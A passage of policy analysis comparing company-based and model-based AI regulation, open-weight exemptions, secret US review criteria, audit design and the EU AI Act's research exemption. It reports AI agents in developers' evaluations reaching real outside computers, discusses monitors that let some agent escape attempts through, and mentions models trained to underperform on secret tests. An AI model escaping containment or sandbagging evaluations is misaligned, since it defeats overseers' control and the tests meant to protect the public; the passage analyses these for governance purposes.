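A law can use one unit to decide who must act and another to decide what they must test. For example, it could select companies by their spending and then require them to test each new model for dangerous abilities.

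In a reply quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, Ball writes that cities can license robotaxis, for example, while the development of frontier models is interstate commerce and calls for federal law. Under this division, local governments would set the rules for applications, and the federal government would deal only with a few developers.

### Whom a spending line would miss

Hypothetical companies make the effects of a spending threshold easiest to see. Suppose one rule covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and another covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

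| Company | Yearly AI spending | Largest training run (operations) | Covered by the company rule? | Covered by the model rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with many medium-sized models | $5 billion | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Start-up with one very large model | $400 million | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Small firm that builds a hacking agent on an open-weight model | $30 million | Only fine-tuning | No | No |
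| Carmaker developing driver assistance | $2 billion | 10^24 | Yes | No |

The company rule correctly includes the large developer, whose agents could cause trouble inside the company regardless of how big its largest model is. It also includes the carmaker, which poses quite different risks. Counting only spending on general-purpose models would exclude the carmaker, but then the rule would again depend on a definition of a model. Both rules miss the small firm with the hacking agent, although its product may be the most dangerous of the four.

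Small developers will matter more as costs fall. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell tenfold each year, matching a model that cost $1 billion to develop this year would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. The company line would cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but not those who followed. This result is defensible because the first developer's tests and warnings would give everyone else time to prepare. That argument is stronger for software flaws, which companies can fix, than for biological weapons, against which protection may take years.

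Companies could also organize themselves to stay below the spending threshold. A group might split its research between subsidiaries, or a start-up might receive computing power from an investor instead of buying it. Nolan mentions Discovery Loop, a new company that four senior Google researchers founded to automate parts of scientific research. Alphabet, Google's parent, is investing in the company and supplying computing resources for at least the first year. There is no suggestion that anyone chose this arrangement to avoid a rule, but a spending threshold would have to specify whether such support counts and toward which company's total.

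A spending threshold spares small firms the fixed costs of compliance. If audits, reports and a compliance team cost $20 million a year, they take 0.4% of a $5 billion budget but 5% of a $400 million one. The threshold also gives a growing company a reason to keep its spending just below it, unless the duties increase gradually.

### Open weights and the advantage of incumbents

The US review framework applies to models but appears to leave out those with open weights. Nolan reports that this exclusion worries some developers of open models. They would face fewer obstacles, but customers might prefer a closed model that appeared to have government approval. Developers of open models are also unsure whether they could submit one if they wanted to.

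The exclusion is hard to justify on grounds of risk. Nolan points out that it would exempt the models that worry US officials most, the open-weight releases by the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary US review could hardly have compelled those companies to take part anyway. But a review would be especially useful before an American developer publishes weights, because publication is irreversible.

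A company-based scheme could cover a large developer whether or not it published its weights, but it could do little about the people who download those weights. A promise by six American companies also would not bind a foreign rival, which might then attract customers who wanted fewer restrictions.

Secrecy adds to the advantage of the largest companies. A source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the text published. A company that knows the criteria can prepare for them while training a model, but its rivals have to guess. The government has good reason to keep its cyber tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on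 them. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the procedure for submitting one.

Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. She argues that people should be able to see and question that oversight. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, expects the closed process to become more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach. Although Trahan wants more public oversight and Thierer wants less regulation, both object to rules that can be read only by those subject to them.

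### Audits that can pass weak controls

Company-based duties can also become box-ticking. Under the Joint Commitment, the external auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its monitoring to catch 60% of attempts by agents to reach outside systems, and tests show that it does. The auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, although an agent that made three independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of getting at least one past it.

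An auditor needs to judge the intention too. METR's reviewers did this with Anthropic when they asked whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion about catastrophic risk. Such a review takes more expertise and access than checking that a committee met and staff completed their forms. It is also more likely to annoy the company, which chooses the auditor under the accord.

Tests of models help make these audits more reliable. If an auditor can put an agent in a copy of the company's test environment and see whether it reaches the outside, the result does not depend on how well the company has documented its controls. The accord allows an "evaluator" to do the external check, so a company could choose either this kind of test or a review of paperwork.

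### The research exemption in EU law

The European Union has the powers that the US accord lacks, but its law may not cover what happened inside the developers' test environments. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

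Some lawyers argue that a research exemption protects the companies. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". OpenAI's agents were part of an evaluation of an unreleased model, which seems to fit this wording closely.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real computers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data, and an accidental break-in does not clearly fit that definition. The exclusion also ends once the developer puts the model on the market, so it would give less protection for later tests of a released model such as Mythos 5.

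The Commission may have a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as its use. OpenAI and Anthropic already have models on the European market, and both have signed the safety chapter of the code of practice. The Commission could therefore ask whether their risk assessments properly covered how they test powerful agents, without treating each experiment as a regulated activity. The difficult legal question is whether that duty can cover the testing of an unreleased model, despite Article 2.

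The exemption is reasonable because a university or start-up should be able to try out an idea without first preparing it for sale. Most such experiments cannot hurt anyone outside the organization, but an agent with strong hacking skills and a possible route to the internet can do so whether or not its developer intends to sell it.
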